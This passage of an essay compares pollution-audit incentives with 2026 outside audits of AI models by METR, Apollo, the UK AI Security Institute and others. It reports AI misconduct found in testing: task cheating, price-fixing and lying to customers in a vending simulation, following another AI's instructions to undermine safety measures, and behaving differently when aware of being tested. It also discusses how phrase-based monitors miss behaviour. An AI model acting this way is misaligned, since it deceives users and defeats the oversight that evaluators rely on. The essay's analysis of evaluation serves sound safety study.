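
Under the ordinary arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the repeat checks found that 59% did. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit, with 73% falling between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the repeat checks. The next table shows how far the auditors' reports departed from the repeat checks for all the pollutants.

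| Auditors' reports compared with repeat checks | Ordinary arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Extra readings within the legal limit | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |
| Extra readings just below the limit | 27.0 points | 8.5 points |
| Average reported pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 too low | 0.09 too low |

The new arrangement removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Better auditors can't explain the drop, because some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once and reported compliance less often under the new one.

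Advance notice of the audits can't explain most of the gap. Plants knew the date of the audit but not of the repeat check, so they could have run cleaner on audit days. But the gap nearly disappeared under the new arrangement, which also used scheduled visits.

Plants under the new arrangement also polluted less. In a survey about six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. A few extremely high readings at plants under the ordinary arrangement account for part of the average difference. Capping these readings lowers the estimate to 0.14 or 0.11 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues think the readings are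 genuine because those plants had a history of violations.

### What the package leaves unsettled

The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, the higher fee or the repeat checks, because every plant in the new group got all of them. The reward for accuracy began later, at the start of the second year, so there is some separate evidence of its effect. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at that point, though something else could have changed at the same time.

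The parts probably also depend on one another. An auditor could take a higher fee and keep inventing readings if nobody checked them. Repeat checks would do less if plants could still hire auditors known for leniency. Random assignment alone would leave the auditor with a fee too small to pay for the laboratory work. For example, an AI company that adopted only a fixed fee would have no grounds to expect an 80% fall in false reports.

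Governments have copied parts of the package. Gujarat changed its scheme after the study, according to Mongabay India's *external auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). India's 2025 national rules assign projects to auditors at random, according to Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*. But Mongabay India reports that the rules leave payment to later guidelines, and that companies can still hire auditors to check their own compliance.

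The auditors and the engineering colleges used the same equipment and procedures, so the experiment changed the auditors' incentives, not the instrument. It is strong evidence about the effect of having a stake in the outcome, but it doesn't test for mistaken assumptions made in good faith. If the standard procedure had sampled the wrong pipe, the auditor and the college would have agreed on the wrong number.

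In a pollution audit, a second laboratory can measure the same chimney ten days later, and the regulator can pay the auditor according to how closely the two readings match. This method is harder to apply to AI audits because no comparable reference exists for a model's honesty. A similar bonus might only reward auditors for agreeing with whoever did the checking.

### Secret tests and renewed tests

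Even an auditor with no stake in the result faces a developer that has one and can train its model for the test. Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026) model this as a game in *Strategic Evaluation*. Society cares about many tasks, but the evaluator knows only some of them. The developer has limited resources, often knows about more tasks than the evaluator does, and trains its model to maximize its expected score.

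In a simple hypothetical case, society cares equally about mathematics, programming, honesty, and safety in Swahili, but the evaluator has tests only for the first two. A model's score on each skill is the square root of the share of training effort the developer devotes to that skill, so returns diminish. If the evaluator announces its tests, the developer splits its effort between mathematics and programming. If the evaluator says only that it will pick a test at random from a private collection, and the developer thinks all four skills are equally likely to be tested, the developer spreads its effort evenly across them.

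| | Mathematics and programming, each | Honesty and Swahili safety, each | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced tests | 0.71 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Secret tests | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Secrecy lowers the score that the evaluator sees, from 0.71 to 0.50, but produces a better model. It even improves two skills that the evaluator can't test. This works only because the developer overestimates what is in the collection. Truong and colleagues prove a limit on what society loses when the developer's belief is wrong:

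loss ≤ 4 × B × D

B is the largest difference in score that any two models can have on one task. D is the distance between the developer's belief about the test and society's priorities, calculated by adding up the differences in probability across all tasks and halving the total. If the two match exactly, D is zero and so is the loss.

Repeated testing gradually removes this advantage. A developer that sees only tests of mathematics or programming will eventually stop training for honesty. In the model, the developer starts with a correct view of society's priorities and updates it after each round of testing. After t rounds with k tasks each, it has seen m = k × t tasks and gives them a weight of m ÷ (m + N), where N is the number of tasks society cares about. The table uses N = 400.

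| Rounds | 1 task per round | 10 tasks per round | 10 tasks per round, with 10% renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 20% | 14% |
| 40 | 9% | 50% | 20% |
| 200 | 33% | 83% | 20% |

Showing fewer tasks slows the leak but makes the scores noisier. Scores based on ten tasks per round have about a third of the random error of scores based on one. The formula also makes the developer fairly slow to learn, because it gives the original belief as much weight as 400 observations. A developer that gave its original belief less weight would learn faster.

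In the last column, renewal means the evaluator finds a neglected area each round and shifts 10% of its test towards it. Old observations then go out of date as fast as new ones arrive, so the developer's knowledge levels off. The test also improves. After 20 rounds, only about 12% of its original mismatch with society's priorities remains, plus an error that persists because the corrections are imprecise.

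New questions about the same skills are not enough, because the developer can still learn which skills the evaluator tests. The evaluator has to find out what its tests miss, for instance from users' complaints about failures the tests didn't predict. Keeping the tests secret limits the influence of the developer's stake in the outcome, but the evaluator still needs to correct its own assumptions by updating them.

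Truong and colleagues also ran a simulation based on 48 AI systems' answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions. The simulation had 400 tasks and eight underlying skills, four of which the evaluator didn't know about. Without renewal, the harm from the developer's specialisation kept growing, and it grew faster when the evaluator showed more tasks. With renewal, the harm rose at first and then fell. Because the developer's behaviour was simulated, the result illustrates the theory but doesn't show how actual companies respond.

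Evaluators may struggle to keep renewing their tests. HELM added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers were producing hundreds a year. Keeping a test secret also prevents outsiders from checking it for the auditor's mistakes. An auditor could publish its tasks after retiring them, but others could then look for mistakes only after the tasks had been used.

### The case for insiders

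Many regulated companies organise their checks in three "lines of defence". The staff who do the work are responsible for doing it properly. Risk and compliance specialists, who are separate from those staff but not fully independent, oversee the controls. Internal auditors report directly to the board. Each line is further from the work than the one before and has less reason to approve it, but everyone involved works for the same company. *Frontier AI Auditing* accepts that internal auditors can have some independence from product teams, but does not count internal audit alone as credible assurance.

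Insiders know which logs are incomplete and what changed last week, and they can check a suspicious result the same day. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that even the most limited outside audit would take weeks or months and cost $300,000 to $600,000, and that the auditor would still rely heavily on the company's word. An outsider who sees very little may well be less accurate than an insider with a mild bias.

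Evidence from credit ratings suggests that an insider's role matters a great deal. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Griffin and Tang that compared two teams inside one rating agency, one that dealt with business and one that monitored existing ratings. The monitoring team judged complex debt securities more accurately, and the gap between the teams predicted later downgrades. Moving the work outside doesn't help much if the client still has power over the auditor. Strobl and Xia, also in 2011, compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

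Charnock and colleagues propose a compromise, which is to give outsiders an insider's access. It is then hard to decide how long an auditor should stay. Duflo and colleagues suggest more than a year where learning a client's books is expensive, but they also cite work by Bazerman and others, who argue that auditors can't remain impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. A long fixed term that the client can't extend or cut short would keep most of the knowledge without giving the auditor a reason to please the client to keep the contract, although it wouldn't prevent personal loyalty.

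Outsiders also bring their own assumptions. An African research community controlled the design of Uhura, a test of language models in African languages, but it translated existing English tests. Adan and colleagues warn that this may have imported Western ideas of what to evaluate. An outside auditor of Nao's autonomy might just as easily begin by searching for "Should I".

### When several biased measurements are better than one

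Since every builder has assumptions, it can be better to combine several imperfect measurements than to rely on a single independent one. Suppose n measurements have an error c in common, and each also has an error of its own, of typical size s, unrelated to the others. The typical error of their average is then

√(c² + s² ÷ n)

Averaging shrinks only the error specific to each measurement. In this invented example, a single independent auditor has no stake but is typically wrong by 5 points because of its own assumptions. The alternative is the average of four measurements by interested parties, each with its own error of about 6 points.

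| Error that all four have in common | Typical error of their average | Typical error of the independent auditor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 5 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 6 | 6.7 | 5 |

Four biased measurements are better than one when their biases mostly differ. The biases of a developer, a rival company, a customer and a campaign group might well differ, since they want different results. Four contractors who all hope for more work from the developer would largely share a bias, as would four auditors who all use the same judge model.

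Comparing the measurements before averaging them is also useful, because disagreements show where to look. What a disagreement can reveal depends on whether the parties or their methods differ. In Gujarat, a second party using the same method exposed false reports, but exposing a bad method takes a second method, such as having a person read Nao's transcripts instead of a program searching them for phrases. For its highest level of assurance, *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for several audit teams with no shared dependencies. These teams could provide both kinds of check if they also choose their methods separately.

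An interested party must not be able to choose which measurement to report after seeing the results. If four measurements share no common error and each is typically off by 6 points, the highest will be about 6 points too high on average, so a developer that quoted only the highest would lose the benefit of having four. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors register their questions, metrics and criteria before they see any results. If there are several measurements, auditors should also register how they will combine them.

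## Outside audits of AI developers in 2026

Outsiders examined leading AI models in two main ways in 2026. Some tested a model themselves, usually for a few days before its release, and others reviewed the developer's written argument that the model was safe. The best-documented examples involve Anthropic, which is unusually open, so they are probably among the better outside audits.

### METR's review of a risk report

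METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through harmful actions of its own. METR began work on February 11, after Anthropic released the model, so the review could not affect the decision to release it.

Anthropic gave METR the full report, including five passages it had removed from the public version, and a draft critique by its internal reviewers. It also answered more than two dozen questions. METR designed no new tests for the review and relied on Anthropic's evidence, some outside research, and its earlier results from testing Claude models on its own software tasks.

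METR rated 15 claims. It agreed with nine, mostly agreed with five and was uncertain about one, but it found significant problems in the reasoning behind eight of the 15. The table shows its ratings for the main conclusion and the four claims that supported it.

| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | METR's view |
|---|---|---|
| The risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions is very low but not negligible | Significant problems | Agrees |
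| Anthropic's training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent goals | Significant problems | Mostly agrees |
| The alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals | Sufficient | Agrees |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Significant problems | Uncertain |
| The model's limited abilities make ambitious harm very difficult under Anthropic's safeguards | Significant problems | Agrees |

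An assessment that finds no dangerous goals is reassuring only if it would have found any that existed, and METR was uncertain about that. It expected models to recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial, and a model might behave differently when it knows it is being tested. METR had also found 19 runs in its own work in which Opus 4.6 cheated on its tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it had used different software and detection methods for the two models.

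METR said it would have been less confident in the main conclusion if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A developer has no such evidence when it decides whether to release a model.

METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what Opus 4.6 couldn't do. The company relied mainly on its survey of 16 employees. METR pointed out that two of them had at first said the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and three had said it likely soon could. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, and METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them.

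The five may have misunderstood the question. But if Anthropic questioned only them, it could discover a mistaken "yes" but not a mistaken "no". Psychologists who recheck only their disappointing results bias their findings in the same way.

In private answers to METR, Anthropic said that Claude's check of the training tasks for power-seeking had failed to run on 4% of them. Anthropic staff had done a basic check of those tasks, which substantially reduced METR's concern. Anthropic also disclosed problems with the method behind its SHADE-Arena results and said that Opus 4.6 probably performed worse on that test than its published score suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's score but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

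METR dropped three of its objections because of information that Anthropic supplied privately. Readers have to trust METR's judgement on those points, although that is better than having only Anthropic's.

METR made two recommendations that apply to self-measurement in general. It advised Anthropic to use several language models for important reviews, ideally with people checking the results. It also suggested setting aside some assessment methods that nobody at the company may train or tune a model against.

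### Two versions and a veto

METR wrote two versions of its review because Anthropic revised the risk report after reading METR's draft. One covers the February 11 report, and the other covers the March 3 revision. In the later version, METR dropped two significant objections, six minor ones, and one that private answers had already settled. Readers can compare the two versions to see what the audit changed. If they had only the later one, they would think that the original report had been sounder and that METR had found less.

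Anthropic had more power over publication than the narrow right to redact that Charnock and colleagues propose. A nondisclosure agreement let it remove sensitive information, and because the process was still a pilot, it could also veto the whole review. METR ended up rewording only one minor point, about how the training of Opus 4.6 differed from that of Opus 4.5. METR wants future agreements to cover only redactions.

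METR could tell the public throughout that it was doing the review, which limits what a developer can hide with a veto. Suppose a developer invites ten reviews and vetoes the two unfavourable ones. Readers would see only the eight favourable reviews, but they would notice that two were missing if the reviewers had announced all ten at the start.

### Apollo Research's decision not to give a verdict

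Anthropic gave Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception and hidden aims, one early version of Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026 and another on January 26. Apollo found no extreme misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but the model often remarked that it might be in an evaluation. Apollo decided that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would have taken a significant amount of time, and gave no formal assessment. In a joint summary in the system card, Anthropic and Apollo said that the testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

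A test is less informative when a badly behaved model can recognise it. As an invented example, suppose a well-behaved model passes a test 95% of the time. A badly behaved model also passes 95% of the time if it recognises the test, but only 20% of the time if it doesn't. If the bad model never recognises the test, the good model is 4.8 times as likely to pass. If the bad model recognises it half the time, the ratio falls to 1.7, and at 90% it falls to 1.1, so the tester learns almost nothing from a pass.

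Apollo could truthfully have reported only that it found no extreme misbehaviour, and many readers would have taken this as a clean result. Apollo also had little time for new experiments, because Anthropic published the system card within two weeks of giving Apollo the first version.

The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of the same model for three working days and found no case in which it sabotaged safety research. The model mentioned being in a test in only 2.3% of interactions. This seems to conflict with what Apollo saw, but the two organisations ran different tests, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. When the institute asked Opus 4.6 which of two conversations was an evaluation, the model was right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The institute gave this kind of awareness as one reason for caution about its results.

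Vending-Bench 2, a test from the company Andon Labs, has a model run a simulated vending-machine business, mainly to measure how capable the model is. Opus 4.6 achieved the best result yet, but Andon Labs noticed that the model had also fixed prices with competitors and lied to customers about refunds. Anthropic points out that the test's instructions were unusually direct in telling the model to maximise profit. That is fair, but an operator could easily give a real agent similar instructions.

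### The tests of Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5

Anthropic itself ran the Petri comparison with other developers' models for Opus 4.6. For Opus 4.8, Meridian Labs, which by then maintained Petri, ran it with the UK institute. Andon Labs again used Vending-Bench 2.

| Tester and model | Instrument | Access |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, Opus 4.6 | Its own tests | An early version, for three working days |
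| Apollo Research, Opus 4.6 | Its own preliminary tests | Two early versions, less than two weeks before the system card |
| Meridian Labs and the UK institute, Opus 4.8 | Petri, which Anthropic first released | Enough to run 346 scenarios |
| UK AI Security Institute, Opus 4.8 | Its own tests | An early version |
| METR, Mythos 5 | 38 of its own software tasks | A pre-release version and a little extra information |

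Petri's results are useful for comparing developers, since every model faces the same scenarios. But Petri's six measures have roughly the same definitions as those in Anthropic's internal audit, so the test reflects Anthropic's idea of good behaviour even though others ran it. Meridian Labs and the institute also briefly reviewed the transcripts and found one clear case of seriously concerning behaviour by Opus 4.8, which followed another AI system's instructions to undermine safety measures.

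The institute's own tests are a better check on Anthropic's assumptions because the institute chose what to look for. According to the institute's statement in Anthropic's system card, Opus 4.8 never set out to compromise safety research. When the testers inserted the beginning of such an attempt into the model's record, the model continued it in 1% of cases, versus 0% for Opus 4.7 and 7% for Claude Mythos Preview. The institute warned that these beginnings were artificial and that its tests covered few scenarios.

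Andon Labs found no clear case in Opus 4.8 of the misconduct it had seen in other recent models. Anthropic had discovered that training Opus 4.7 in business skills contributed to dishonesty, and it left that training out for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 also made less money in the Vending-Bench simulation, partly because it fell for more scams. If Anthropic keeps adjusting its training in response to how models behave in the simulation, the test will gradually become less useful as an independent check.

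METR's June test of whether Claude Mythos 5 could automate AI research was much more limited than its review of the Opus 4.6 report. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, but the tasks were too few and too easy to show the upper limit of its abilities. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate projects lasting several weeks, but said that a more confident answer would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic. Anthropic included this reservation in the body of the system card, but in the executive summary it mentioned only that METR's testing was consistent with the company's conclusion.

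All the results in the table appear in Anthropic's system cards, so the company decided how to introduce and summarise them. Readers also can't tell from a system card whether it leaves out another tester's work. Payment is less of a concern for the UK institute, which is a government body and doesn't depend on Anthropic for business. METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report contains no statement about who paid for the review.

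### How much published evaluation comes from developers

Readers usually can't find a second party's result to check a model's score against. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, and that party was usually not the developer.

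| Type of benchmark | Share with results from the developer alone |
|---|---|
| Agents | 15.1% |
| General ability | 12.5% |
| Safety | 0.8% |

The safety figure is less reassuring than it looks because the collection mainly covers benchmarks that outsiders can run. It draws on leaderboards, common testing software and contributions from researchers, so it is a poor guide to the private tests that developers rely on when they release a model. For example, Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Opus 4.8 in-house. No outsider could repeat its main behavioural audit without Anthropic's help. That audit consisted of about 2,600 sessions, some of which could include copies of the company's internal code.

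Developers also disclosed less about how they had tested. For 180 combinations, Reuel and colleagues had results from both the developer and an outside party. The outside parties had disclosed an average of 16.6% of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the developers had disclosed 0.0%.

When several organisations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. The threshold doesn't account for chance, and the organisations may have set up the test differently, so these differences don't show that anyone exaggerated. It is hard to find out why the scores differ because so few settings were disclosed.

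The EvalEval Coalition, the research group behind the collection, advises developers to invite independent tests, especially of safety claims. In *Evaluation Cards for Model Developers*, it calls a category with only the developer's own results a "visible blind spot". The group's labels are also limited, because they depend on evaluators to report their own relationship with the developer, and the designers of the violence risk tools often failed to disclose theirs.

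### Why developers limit access

Developers cite trade secrets, public safety and competition as reasons for withholding information. Anthropic removed four passages from the Opus 4.6 risk report to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR read all five and thought that publishing them would have done Anthropic some harm and added little to what the public knew about the risk. However, it thought that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little harm, and that another contained commercially sensitive information but no intellectual property.

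In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic says competition prevents it from being fully open about how much AI speeds up its research. It reports that the effect is well short of doubling the overall pace of progress, but readers can't check this from the published figures.

These are better reasons for keeping information from the public than from an auditor. An auditor who has signed a nondisclosure agreement can read the secret material and tell readers whether it matters, as METR did with the five passages. For Mythos 5, METR got only "a small amount" of extra information, which wasn't enough to do this.

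### What laws and agreements require

The laws in force mostly let developers decide whether to use outside auditors. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, but doesn't require them to hire an outsider. It also lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a model itself, demand access to it and appoint independent experts. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice of 2025 agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate such models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company searches for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as passed in 2025, requires large developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to use any.

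Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an agreement with President Trump on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump called its standards "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

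Each company promised to have an external auditor or evaluator check whether its controls, monitoring and detection systems work. The auditor will report to an independent committee of the company's board. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not provide for a common, government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing.

On December 3 the White House announced dates for carrying this out. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. They also aim to have the board committees review compliance by the January date. The companies may therefore hire auditors a month before they have agreed minimum standards to audit against.

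The accord's audit arrangement resembles the one that failed in Gujarat, where each factory chose and paid its own pollution auditor. The Gujarat auditors at least had to send their readings to a regulator, whereas the accord's auditors report to the company's board. An evaluator with a reputation to protect may behave better than a poorly paid pollution auditor did, but the public would have trouble finding out unless someone else repeated the checks.

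The accord also directs auditors to examine the companies' controls, a narrower task than checking whether a model behaves well. Suppose a company's monitoring program flags every transcript that contains one of 50 suspicious phrases. An auditor could confirm that the program finds all 50 without checking whether they are the right phrases. The search for "Should I" had the same weakness, which an auditor would notice only by reading transcripts that the program had not flagged.

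According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, announced on November 9. The signatories include Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, but BetaKit says it isn't yet clear how the commitments will be enforced.

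The Paris Call could help most by getting results published. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that non-sensitive results would go into a public directory, although the French presidency's announcement included no timetable or penalties.

### Checks on an individual agent

An agent like Nao has no comparable outside check. The accord concerns companies, and outside testers examine a model as its developer supplies it. An agent may behave quite differently after accumulating months of notes and instructions, so Opus 4.8's good results would be weak evidence about a particular agent that runs on it.

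Some of the testers' tools could still be useful. Petri is open-source, so an agent's operator could adapt it to give the tested model the agent's self-model file and see how the model behaves in scenarios the agent did not write. This test would leave out most of the agent's history. None of Petri's six reported measures covers asking for permission, so someone would also have to write a new measure, which would have its own assumptions.

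For now, the human partner is the nearest thing to an auditor. Nao's partner could spot design problems without depending on Nao's programs. But a partner who works with an agent every day may come to share its assumptions and may want it to do well.

METR's procedure would also work on a small scale. An agent could give another person its measuring program and a sample of full transcripts, answer that person's written questions, and publish the person's original objections alongside the corrected program. For mirror.py, a good reviewer would have questioned the severity score and asked how many of the requests came after session 60. The agent could have answered both using only the code and the logs. The transcripts are harder to share because a personal agent's conversations are full of its partner's private business, so the reviewer will usually have to be someone the partner already trusts.
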